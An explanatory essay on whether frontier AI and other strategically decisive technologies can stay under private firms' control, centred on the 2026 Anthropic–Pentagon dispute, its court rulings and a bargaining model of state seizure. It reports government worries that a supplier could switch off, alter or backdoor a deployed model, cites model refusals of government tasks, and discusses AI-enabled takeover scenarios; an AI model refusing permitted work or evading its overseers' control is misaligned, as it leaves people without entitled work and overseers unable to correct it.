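# Whether strategically decisive technologies can be left under private firms' control

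## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A technology is strategically decisive if having it changes what a state can do to other states or what they can force it to accept. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Governments tend to want such technologies in their own hands, but the skills, plants and software behind them sometimes belong to private companies, as is the case in 2026 with the most capable artificial intelligence. Whether a state can leave them there is partly a question of fact, about what governments will tolerate and can prevent, and partly a question of who ought to decide how to use such power. People who argue about it often switch between the two questions, and they mean different things by "decisive" and "control".

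The dispute is usually over a technology's key capability rather than the whole technology. The key capability is the part that others cannot soon replace, such as enriched uranium, a launch system, or the weights of a leading AI model (the numbers that training produces and without which the model does not exist).

### Which technologies are decisive

Armies depend on many things that governments don't need to guard closely. An infantry platoon needs machine guns, but *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) does not count them as a strategic asset because most nations can easily build or buy them. The paper rates an asset by multiplying three quantities: its importance to military or economic strength, the externality attached to it, and how far that externality favours one nation over its rivals. The externality is the benefits and risks that firms or single branches of the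 armed forces ignore when left to themselves. Because the three quantities are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

This theory ranks technologies by how much a government's attention adds. Nineteenth-century railways rank high, but the authors note that nuclear weapons may rank low if states already take full account of everything that follows from having them. Decisive technologies are a smaller class, and three tests help identify them: whether the technology changes what rivals can do, whether anyone can replace it quickly, and whether a defence against it can be bought.

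In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written in March 2026 during the American campaign against Iran, the analyst Ben Thompson illustrates how a technology can limit what rivals do. The United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but it cannot treat North Korea the same way, because North Korea has them. Owning the device is not always enough, though. Ding and Dafoe recall that Germany had better radar than Britain early on, but its navy kept the work from its air force. When British bombers came two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent fighters. Britain built its poorer sets into a working air defence.

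How quickly others can replace a technology depends on what makes it hard to obtain. Stealth fighters require knowledge spread through whole organisations, so a rival cannot get them by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Uranium ore looked scarce in the 1940s but turned out to be plentiful. AI is hard to classify because training a leading model takes resources that few firms have, but *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that model weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours once they are out.

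Guns and nuclear weapons differ in whether a state can defend against them. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, notes that American law lets a private citizen own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear weapon. The owner of one nuclear weapon could not defeat the US military, but he could destroy a city of his choice and the military could not stop him. Opinion is sharply divided on whether a state could defend against AI. Thompson expects that the best defence against AI will be more AI, in which case a state could buy a defence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite expectation, that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which some forecasters think would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

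The case that AI is decisive is largely a forecast. Thompson wrote in March 2026 that current models obviously did not rival the US military, and he based his argument on how he expected them to develop.

### What "control" can mean

Government control, in the broad sense, is any power of a state to decide who may build, hold, sell or use a technology. It ranges from licensing to nationalisation, the transfer of a firm or its assets to the state. Control covers four separate powers, which different parties can hold.

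Ownership is the plainest form of control, but a government can own a factory and still leave a private firm to run it. Such a factory is usually called a contractor-operated plant.

Operating a technology means running it from day to day. Stratechery quotes reporting that American officials with access to secret material have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform from the software firm Palantir. The developer, the host and the user were separate parties.

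Deciding on use is the power to determine what the technology may be used for. A supplier claims a share of this power by writing a usage restriction, a term that forbids certain uses, into the contract. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* (2026) sums up the Pentagon's contrary view as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it."

Denying a technology means having the power to keep it from someone else, which doesn't require owning it. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which German explosives makers needed. The British navy's blockade cut off their supply. Similarly, private companies now own advanced computer chips, but US export controls limit who abroad may have them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) cites this power as proof that states still hold some of the chokepoints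 in AI.

Sweeping historical claims often depend on the distinction between owning a technology and controlling its strategic uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* asserts that every technology with both civil and military uses that materially alters state power has come under government authority in its national security applications. This authority is control over strategic uses, not ownership, and the paper's own examples include commercial rocket companies flying under government licences. A firm could therefore own and operate a decisive technology for decades without contradicting the claim.

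A government does not automatically hold all four powers either. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that the United States cannot compel private companies to work for it and mostly has to attract them. The exception is rare use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

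### The state's monopoly on force

Some of the unease about private firms comes from an old idea of what a state is. The best-known version is in the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines a state as the body that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" on its own territory. This is a monopoly on the right to use force, so other people and institutions may use it only as far as the state permits. Licensed security guards and companies that build missiles to a government's order therefore don't break the monopoly.

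Weber also described how states reached this position. Rulers once had to share power with the aristocrats they governed through, who controlled their own means of administration and war. Monarchs gradually took those means away and equipped armies from their own stores, until soldiers no longer owned their equipment.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for wanting this in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English civil wars. In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, he argued that people who promise one another peace need a power that can hold them to it, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He concluded in *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution* that whoever commands the armed forces is sovereign, whatever other arrangements exist. A ruler who gives up the militia keeps the courts "in vain", since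 nobody will carry out their judgments. A later chapter, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, lists the diseases of states. They include a popular subject who wins over the army, as Julius Caesar did, wealth that monopolies gather into a few private hands, and corporations, which Hobbes calls "lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater".

A private holder of military power creates two difficulties for a state of this kind. The first is that the holder might become strong enough to defy the law. Smith worries that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or carry out the will of its people. The second, milder difficulty is that even if the holder is perfectly loyal, the state has to ask it for permission to use force, which the state itself is supposed to grant.

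Neither point shows that a state must own its weapons makers. A company that declines to sell is not using force, and the state loses very little if it can buy the same thing elsewhere. The problem grows as the supplier becomes harder to replace. Hobbes's argument is also difficult to use in a case based on democracy. He thought the sovereign stood above the civil law, that no subject's property could exclude the sovereign's right to it, and that dividing sovereign power dissolved it. Modern constitutions reject all three ideas, and he believed his conclusion about the army could not be separated from the rest.

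### How international law is made

No one holds a monopoly on force between states. Hobbes thought that kingdoms treat each other much as families did before there were governments, each relying on its own strength. International law has developed since then, but no common power enforces it.

States make that law mainly by agreeing to it. They sign treaties, and over time they accept certain practices as binding custom. (Lawyers also recognise a few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty can set aside.) The classic statement comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer over France's objection. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, held that the prosecution was lawful because no rule forbade it. It reasoned that the rules binding states "emanate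 from their own free will", and lawyers have since drawn from the case the principle that a state may do whatever no rule prohibits. A state that has accepted no limit on a new technology is therefore, as a starting point, free to build it. The case itself also required consent, and the judgment, as published by WorldCourts, begins with the "special agreement" that brought it before the court.

The present court, the International Court of Justice, works the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains that only states can be parties to its cases, and that all parties must consent. They can consent for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration accepting what lawyers call compulsory jurisdiction. Despite the name, a state may decline to make the declaration or withdraw it later.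 The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew its acceptance in 1985. Iceland accepted in February 2026, bringing the number of states to seventy-five by the count in ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026), well under half the members of the United Nations. Some acceptances are narrow. In 2023 Canada restricted its own so much, partly by requiring six months' written notice before another state could sue, that Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the change an effective withdrawal.

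A state that loses a case has a legal duty to comply. If it refuses, the other side may ask the UN Security Council to act, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States, can veto the request. The UN also has no army or police force of its own, so its peacekeeping missions rely on troops and officers whom member states choose to lend. Kofi Annan, a former Secretary-General, compared the UN to a fire brigade that can get an engine only once the fire has started.

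International law is compliance-based in the sense that its effect depends on states choosing to comply, because no body above them can compel them. Thompson goes further and calls it "fake". The lack of an enforcer does not by itself show this, since states may have their own reasons to keep a rule.

International law applies even less directly to private firms. A company cannot be a party before the International Court of Justice, and treaties mostly address governments. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law but, as Chesterman points out, only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

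### Why the question is live in 2026

A wartime government programme produced the American atomic bomb, whereas companies produce frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Chesterman, a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise finds that companies in the United States seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. The American military is their customer, and its recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million. In early 2026 that relationship broke down publicly when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of its models and the government moved to cut the company off.

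The US government has not settled how much control it wants. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman reports that by October 2026 it had provided for government review of frontier models before release, but that the review was voluntary and the tests were classified.

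The main positions in the debate are these:

- Thompson holds that the United States will not tolerate a private power that could rival its military, so a firm in that position must submit or expect the government to break it.
- Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, holds that elected leaders, and not corporate executives, should regulate the armed forces.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that a supplier should refuse uses that threaten democratic values where the law has not caught up, or that its models cannot yet perform reliably.
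- The writer Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, holds that a government may cancel a contract it dislikes but attacks private property when it threatens to ruin the supplier.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours regulation at home, international institutions on the nuclear model, and a partnership of firms and allied governments under American leadership.
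- Advocates of open models, Thompson again among them, hold that spreading AI widely is safer than entrusting it to a few responsible stewards.

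## What happened when an AI supplier limited military use in 2026

The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to lift its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. The lawsuits made emails, memos and contract terms public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed.

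### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, through the platforms of partner companies. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

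Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select a target and launch a strike on its own. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The department did not identify any supply chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

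Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged draft contract language. Amodei wanted the limit on surveillance because he thought AI made possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to the weapons use because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

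Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

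Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under those terms, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its accounts. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began cutting off access within days.

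Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It was narrower than his post and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, whether directly or as a subcontractor. Michael had written a four-page memo justifying it the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk the same day. As of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

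### What the limits could do technically

Anthropic restrains Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave in certain ways and to refuse certain tasks. On the commercial version, it also runs software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Finally, customers make a set of promises under its usage policy. Claude Gov has only a weak form of the monitoring software, which cannot block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

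The two disputed restrictions were part of the usage policy. The district court found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. If an officer had told Claude Gov to search through Americans' phone records, the clause itself would not have prevented this. Anthropic could have complained or gone to court if it had found out.

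Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be running a black box, possibly with backdoors, controlled by a hostile party. Lin found no evidence that the company could do this. Once Anthropic hands the model over, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. It also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors.

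Two of the department's other complaints have more support, though not much. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could phone them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a military would understandably hate having to phone a company for permission during an operation. This was the closest the dispute came to a state having to ask a private party before using force.

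The other complaint was that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. The government's record does not make clear whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or just Claude's ability to do the work. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

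The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, instead looked at how Claude is trained. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, and trains it to follow a written constitution of general principles. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon cited refusals in its own work and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC case is weak evidence about Claude Gov because the agency was using the commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

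These two accounts are compatible. Training, unlike a contract term, can make a model refuse an order, and a supplier with strong views about surveillance could train them into its next model. Testing might not reveal it. But this is true of every supplier, which is a difficulty for the government. It conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and said the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that opacity is not unique to Claude. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". So the case for singling out Anthropic rested mostly on what the company might decide later, and very little on how its software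 differed from other suppliers'.

### Two statutes and two rulings

There were two cases because Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit may review action under the second. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global market in information technology had left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has a looser definition. It refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary" and uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of "subvert". The purpose or effect it describes is to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's use.

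Lin ruled on the first law on 27 August, and on nearly every point she ruled for Anthropic. She held that:

- The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had publicly denounced the company's "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown.
- The government had denied the company the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty.
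- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and the department had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.
- Nothing in the statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

She also thought the government had not acted as if it believed its own finding. Besides the email of 4 March, she pointed out that officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive settings while government lawyers defended the designation. Anthropic had begun offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work in April. Lin cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic and the measures other agencies had taken. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor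 it liked.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation under the second law two to one, with Judge Neomi Rao joining Katsas.

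Much of the case depended on the meaning of two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so the law should not reach an American company with no ill intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the majority's response. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning implies a bad motive. Under the majority's test, "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a company that controls how its model behaves, and so declines to allow certain uses, fits the definition whatever its reasons.

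Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of interpretation, considered the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who carry out subversive acts by deception. Anthropic had deceived no one, since its restrictions were written into the contract. She also reasoned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would be more than a risk, because it would be certain to "manipulate" its product.

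The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and both choices help the majority. But "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and introducing unwanted functions, and "otherwise" suggests that it covers similar acts. A refusal to license some uses, stated openly in advance, doesn't seem to fit that list. Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

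The courts also disagreed about speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy did not cause the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department gave it a large contract anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the contract term.

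That timeline is good evidence of why the department stopped wanting Claude in its systems, but weaker evidence of why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from buying Claude for purposes unrelated to defence. Katsas reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed the wider ban and the order to all federal agencies. The two rulings still conflict over the department's motives, but less than the headlines suggest.

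The judges also disagreed about notice. The 2018 law lets the head of an agency delay notice when there is an urgent national security need. The majority was satisfied that the department had told Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards. Lin found no urgency that would justify acting before giving notice.

### What the rival suppliers did

Google, OpenAI and xAI held similar awards, and Hegseth told Amodei that the other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. The remark mattered because a buyer with alternatives has much less reason to coerce a supplier. Hegseth's January order applied to all AI contracts, so a company that wanted a new one faced the same clause.

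OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The details in the court record come largely from an internal memo by Amodei, which reached the press in March. The district court notes that, in the memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater", and accused both of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor on the day it took over some of his business, so his description is hardly neutral. But it does suggest that OpenAI and the department wanted to appear to have some safeguard, even under a clause permitting any lawful use.

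Some employees at the rival companies OpenAI and Google did not share their employers' position. A group of them filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic in both courts.

It is hard to say whether Claude was a key capability for the department. The offers from rivals suggest that it was not. But Hegseth's praise, the six months allowed for the changeover and the threat to compel supply suggest that losing it would harm the department's work.

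### Where the dispute stands

The department reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged that decision too. The D.C. Circuit dealt with both challenges in its September ruling. On 13 October the company asked the court's full bench to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the court to agree, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

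The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order from March. The appeals court there put that case on hold to wait for the Washington case, and the appeal was still pending in October.

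For now, under the two rulings, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's judgment, which she declined to delay even for a week, removed the measures that went further, so other agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may buy it for their other business.

Some agencies were already doing this well before she ruled. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as productive. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying the model. Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing joint work on Mythos.

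### What a supplier may still refuse

The legal dispute was over what the government may do to a supplier that insists on conditions for military use, besides declining to buy from it. Neither court held that a company must sell its product to the military unconditionally, and Anthropic never claimed that the military had to buy from it.

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, a supplier that refuses the department's terms can lose its own contract and its place in every other company's work for the department, without anyone having to show that it meant harm. The department has a respectable reason for wanting this power. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to it, so letting Anthropic's own contract lapse would not have removed the model from military systems. CCIA worries that a law written to keep out foreign spies now lets the department force contract terms on American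 firms.

It is unclear how far that power extends. Software licences commonly forbid some uses, and it is not obvious which licences would fall outside the majority's definition of "deny". The main remaining safeguards require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority was willing to defer to the department on national security judgments, so these safeguards may do little to restrain a determined secretary. Congress could narrow the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill for the following year would prohibit designating a domestic company merely for declining contract terms.

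The more drastic of Hegseth's two threats was to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over Claude without its restrictions. The administration had apparently dropped that idea by the time it announced the designation, as Lawfare observed that week, so the courts also never decided whether the government could have done it.

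## The argument that a state cannot tolerate a private rival in power

Ben Thompson gave the best-known version of this argument in a Stratechery article on 2 March 2026, three days after the Pentagon's deadline passed. Thompson thinks the government and Anthropic would have come into conflict whatever the statutes allowed, whereas both courts treated the dispute over Claude as a question about statutes.

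### From international law to a private firm

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Law between states rests on force, so a rule restrains a state only if another state can enforce it.
2. Some capabilities, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons, limit what even the strongest state can do.
3. A firm that holds such a capability and keeps a say over its use is a rival power.
4. The state will therefore subordinate the firm or destroy it.

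The argument requires only a weaker form of its first premise, that governments use force when the stakes are high, even if law restrains them the rest of the time.

Thompson extends the argument from states to firms using a comparison by Dario Amodei. In January 2026 the United States was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 AI processors to China. Amodei told Bloomberg at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if AI matters that much, the government has an interest in everything Anthropic does, not only in the terms on which it sells Claude to the Pentagon. In his view, the United States would have every reason to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military.

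Amodei was arguing only for keeping chips from a rival state. Someone can think those sales reckless without thinking that every chipmaker threatens the American government. But the comparison does commit him to the view that AI strongly affects the balance of power, which he has argued more loudly than almost anyone. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* describes how this turned against the AI companies. They had compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue that only a few responsible actors should control it, and a government could accept the danger but decide that it should control AI itself.

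Thompson sees two possible resolutions for the United States. Either Anthropic accepts a "subservient position" and leaves final decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Thompson also accepts Palmer Luckey's democratic argument but treats it as separate from his own, which would apply equally to a dictatorship.

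Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei, takes the argument further in Noahpinion. If Anthropic alone built an AI far beyond human ability and kept control of it, he writes, Amodei would in effect be emperor of Earth. If several companies did so, their heads would be warlords with more power than any government. Smith thinks no state would permit either, so the companies must submit to the state or try to overthrow it. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, more crudely expects nationalisation if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also abandons the military.

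This argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* objects that Thompson rests his whole case on an unproven prediction, which is what he usually criticises in people who want to break up monopolies. Thompson presents the argument as conditional, so the objection does not refute it, but it matters for timing. In June 2026 the government stopped foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some people replied that the models were too weak to justify this. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes Thompson's answer that if this model is not powerful enough, "the next one will be, or the one after that". He may well be right about where AI is going, but his forecast has no date, so it is not much help to a government deciding whether to seize a company this year.

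### The argument as a commitment problem

Calling a private rival intolerable doesn't explain why a government would choose a damaging fight instead of a deal. Political scientists have studied the same question about wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose a strong state has an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 without a war.

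Fearon found two main reasons why states might fail to reach a bargain that avoids war. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side doesn't, and they have reasons to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the terms. This happens most clearly when one side is growing stronger. It can promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it can still win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing to build AI far beyond human ability, and considers the commitment problem the bigger danger.

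The same logic gives a simple test for a state facing a rising firm. There are two periods, now and later. In each period the state and the firm divide control of the technology, and full control is worth 1. The state does better to seize the firm now if

p1(1 + d) − c > 1 + d·p2

The terms are:

- **p1** is the state's bargaining power now, meaning the share of control it can expect to win by force today.
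- **p2** is its bargaining power later, after the firm has grown.
- **d** is the weight it puts on the future, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the present).
- **c** is the cost of seizure in the same units, including lawsuits, lost staff and frightened investors.

The left side is the value of seizing the firm. The state gets p1 now and, because seizure settles the matter, p1 again later, discounted by d. It also bears a one-time loss of c. The right side is the value of the best bargain the firm could offer. In the model, this means the firm concedes everything today, so the state gets the full 1. Later the two bargain again, and the state gets only p2. If seizure is worth more than even this offer, no deal available today can satisfy the state.

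Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. In all three cases p1 is 0.95 and d is 0.9.

| Case | p2 | c | Value of seizing | Value of best bargain | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State expects to lose most of its power, seizure is cheap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.605 | 1.27 | Seizure |
| State expects to lose little power, seizure is cheap | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.605 | 1.72 | Bargain |
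| State expects to lose most of its power, seizure is expensive | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.205 | 1.27 | Bargain |

In the first case, seizing is worth 0.95 × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.605 to the state, and the bargain is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27. The firm would concede everything today to avoid seizure, because it would keep 0.7 of the control later, worth 0.63 at present, while a seizure would leave it with less than 0.1. But it has nothing more to offer now, and it can't commit to conceding more later.

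Rearranging the condition makes it easier to interpret:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + c

The left side is the power the state expects to lose, discounted because the loss comes later. The right side is the extra control that the firm can hand over today, plus the cost of seizure. Thompson's conclusion therefore requires both that AI become extremely powerful and that the state expect its own share of control over AI to fall a long way. With the other numbers from the first case, the state no longer gains from seizure once p2 rises above about 0.67 or c rises above about 0.53. The same is true if d falls below about 0.38, so a president who cares mainly about the next election might leave the firm alone.

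Thompson reasons the same way about China, though without the algebra. China depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and this gives it a reason to leave Taiwan alone. If the United States cuts China off, China would lose less by destroying TSMC. If AI is also as powerful as Amodei expects, China would lose more by waiting. In the model, c and p2 both fall, and both changes favour an attack. Thompson would therefore let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best and let its companies use TSMC's factories, although he admits that this would strengthen Chinese AI.

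### Small disputes and hidden growth

The model also helps explain why two contract terms caused so much trouble. Powell (2006) showed that the mechanism behind preventive war also operates when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power. His example is the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. By the same logic, conceding a minor contract term can do a party serious harm if it determines who concedes next time. Anthropic said the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had not held up the military's use of Claude. The Takshashila Institution considered both sides' stances somewhat performative given what the technology can do today, and thought the real dispute was over who sets the terms in future.

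A firm also has some choice about how threatening it becomes. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, whereas theories of preventive war often treat shifts as happening on their own, as when one economy outgrows another. Their model predicts peace if rivals can see the investment perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters the weaker side from making it. If the investment can stay hidden, the weaker side may try to complete it before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion.

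Outsiders can detect an AI company's data centres much more easily than they can tell what an unreleased model can do. If the state cannot tell whether p2 will be 0.8 or 0.3, and the other numbers are the same as in the first case, it would seize the firm once it thought the probability that p2 will be 0.3 was a little over one in four. Credible inspection would therefore protect a harmless firm from seizure, as well as protecting the state. Thompson's warning that a company which won't be subservient is "not gonna be allowed to build a power base" works as a deterrent because the company can still decide not to build one.

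### How a firm differs from a rising state

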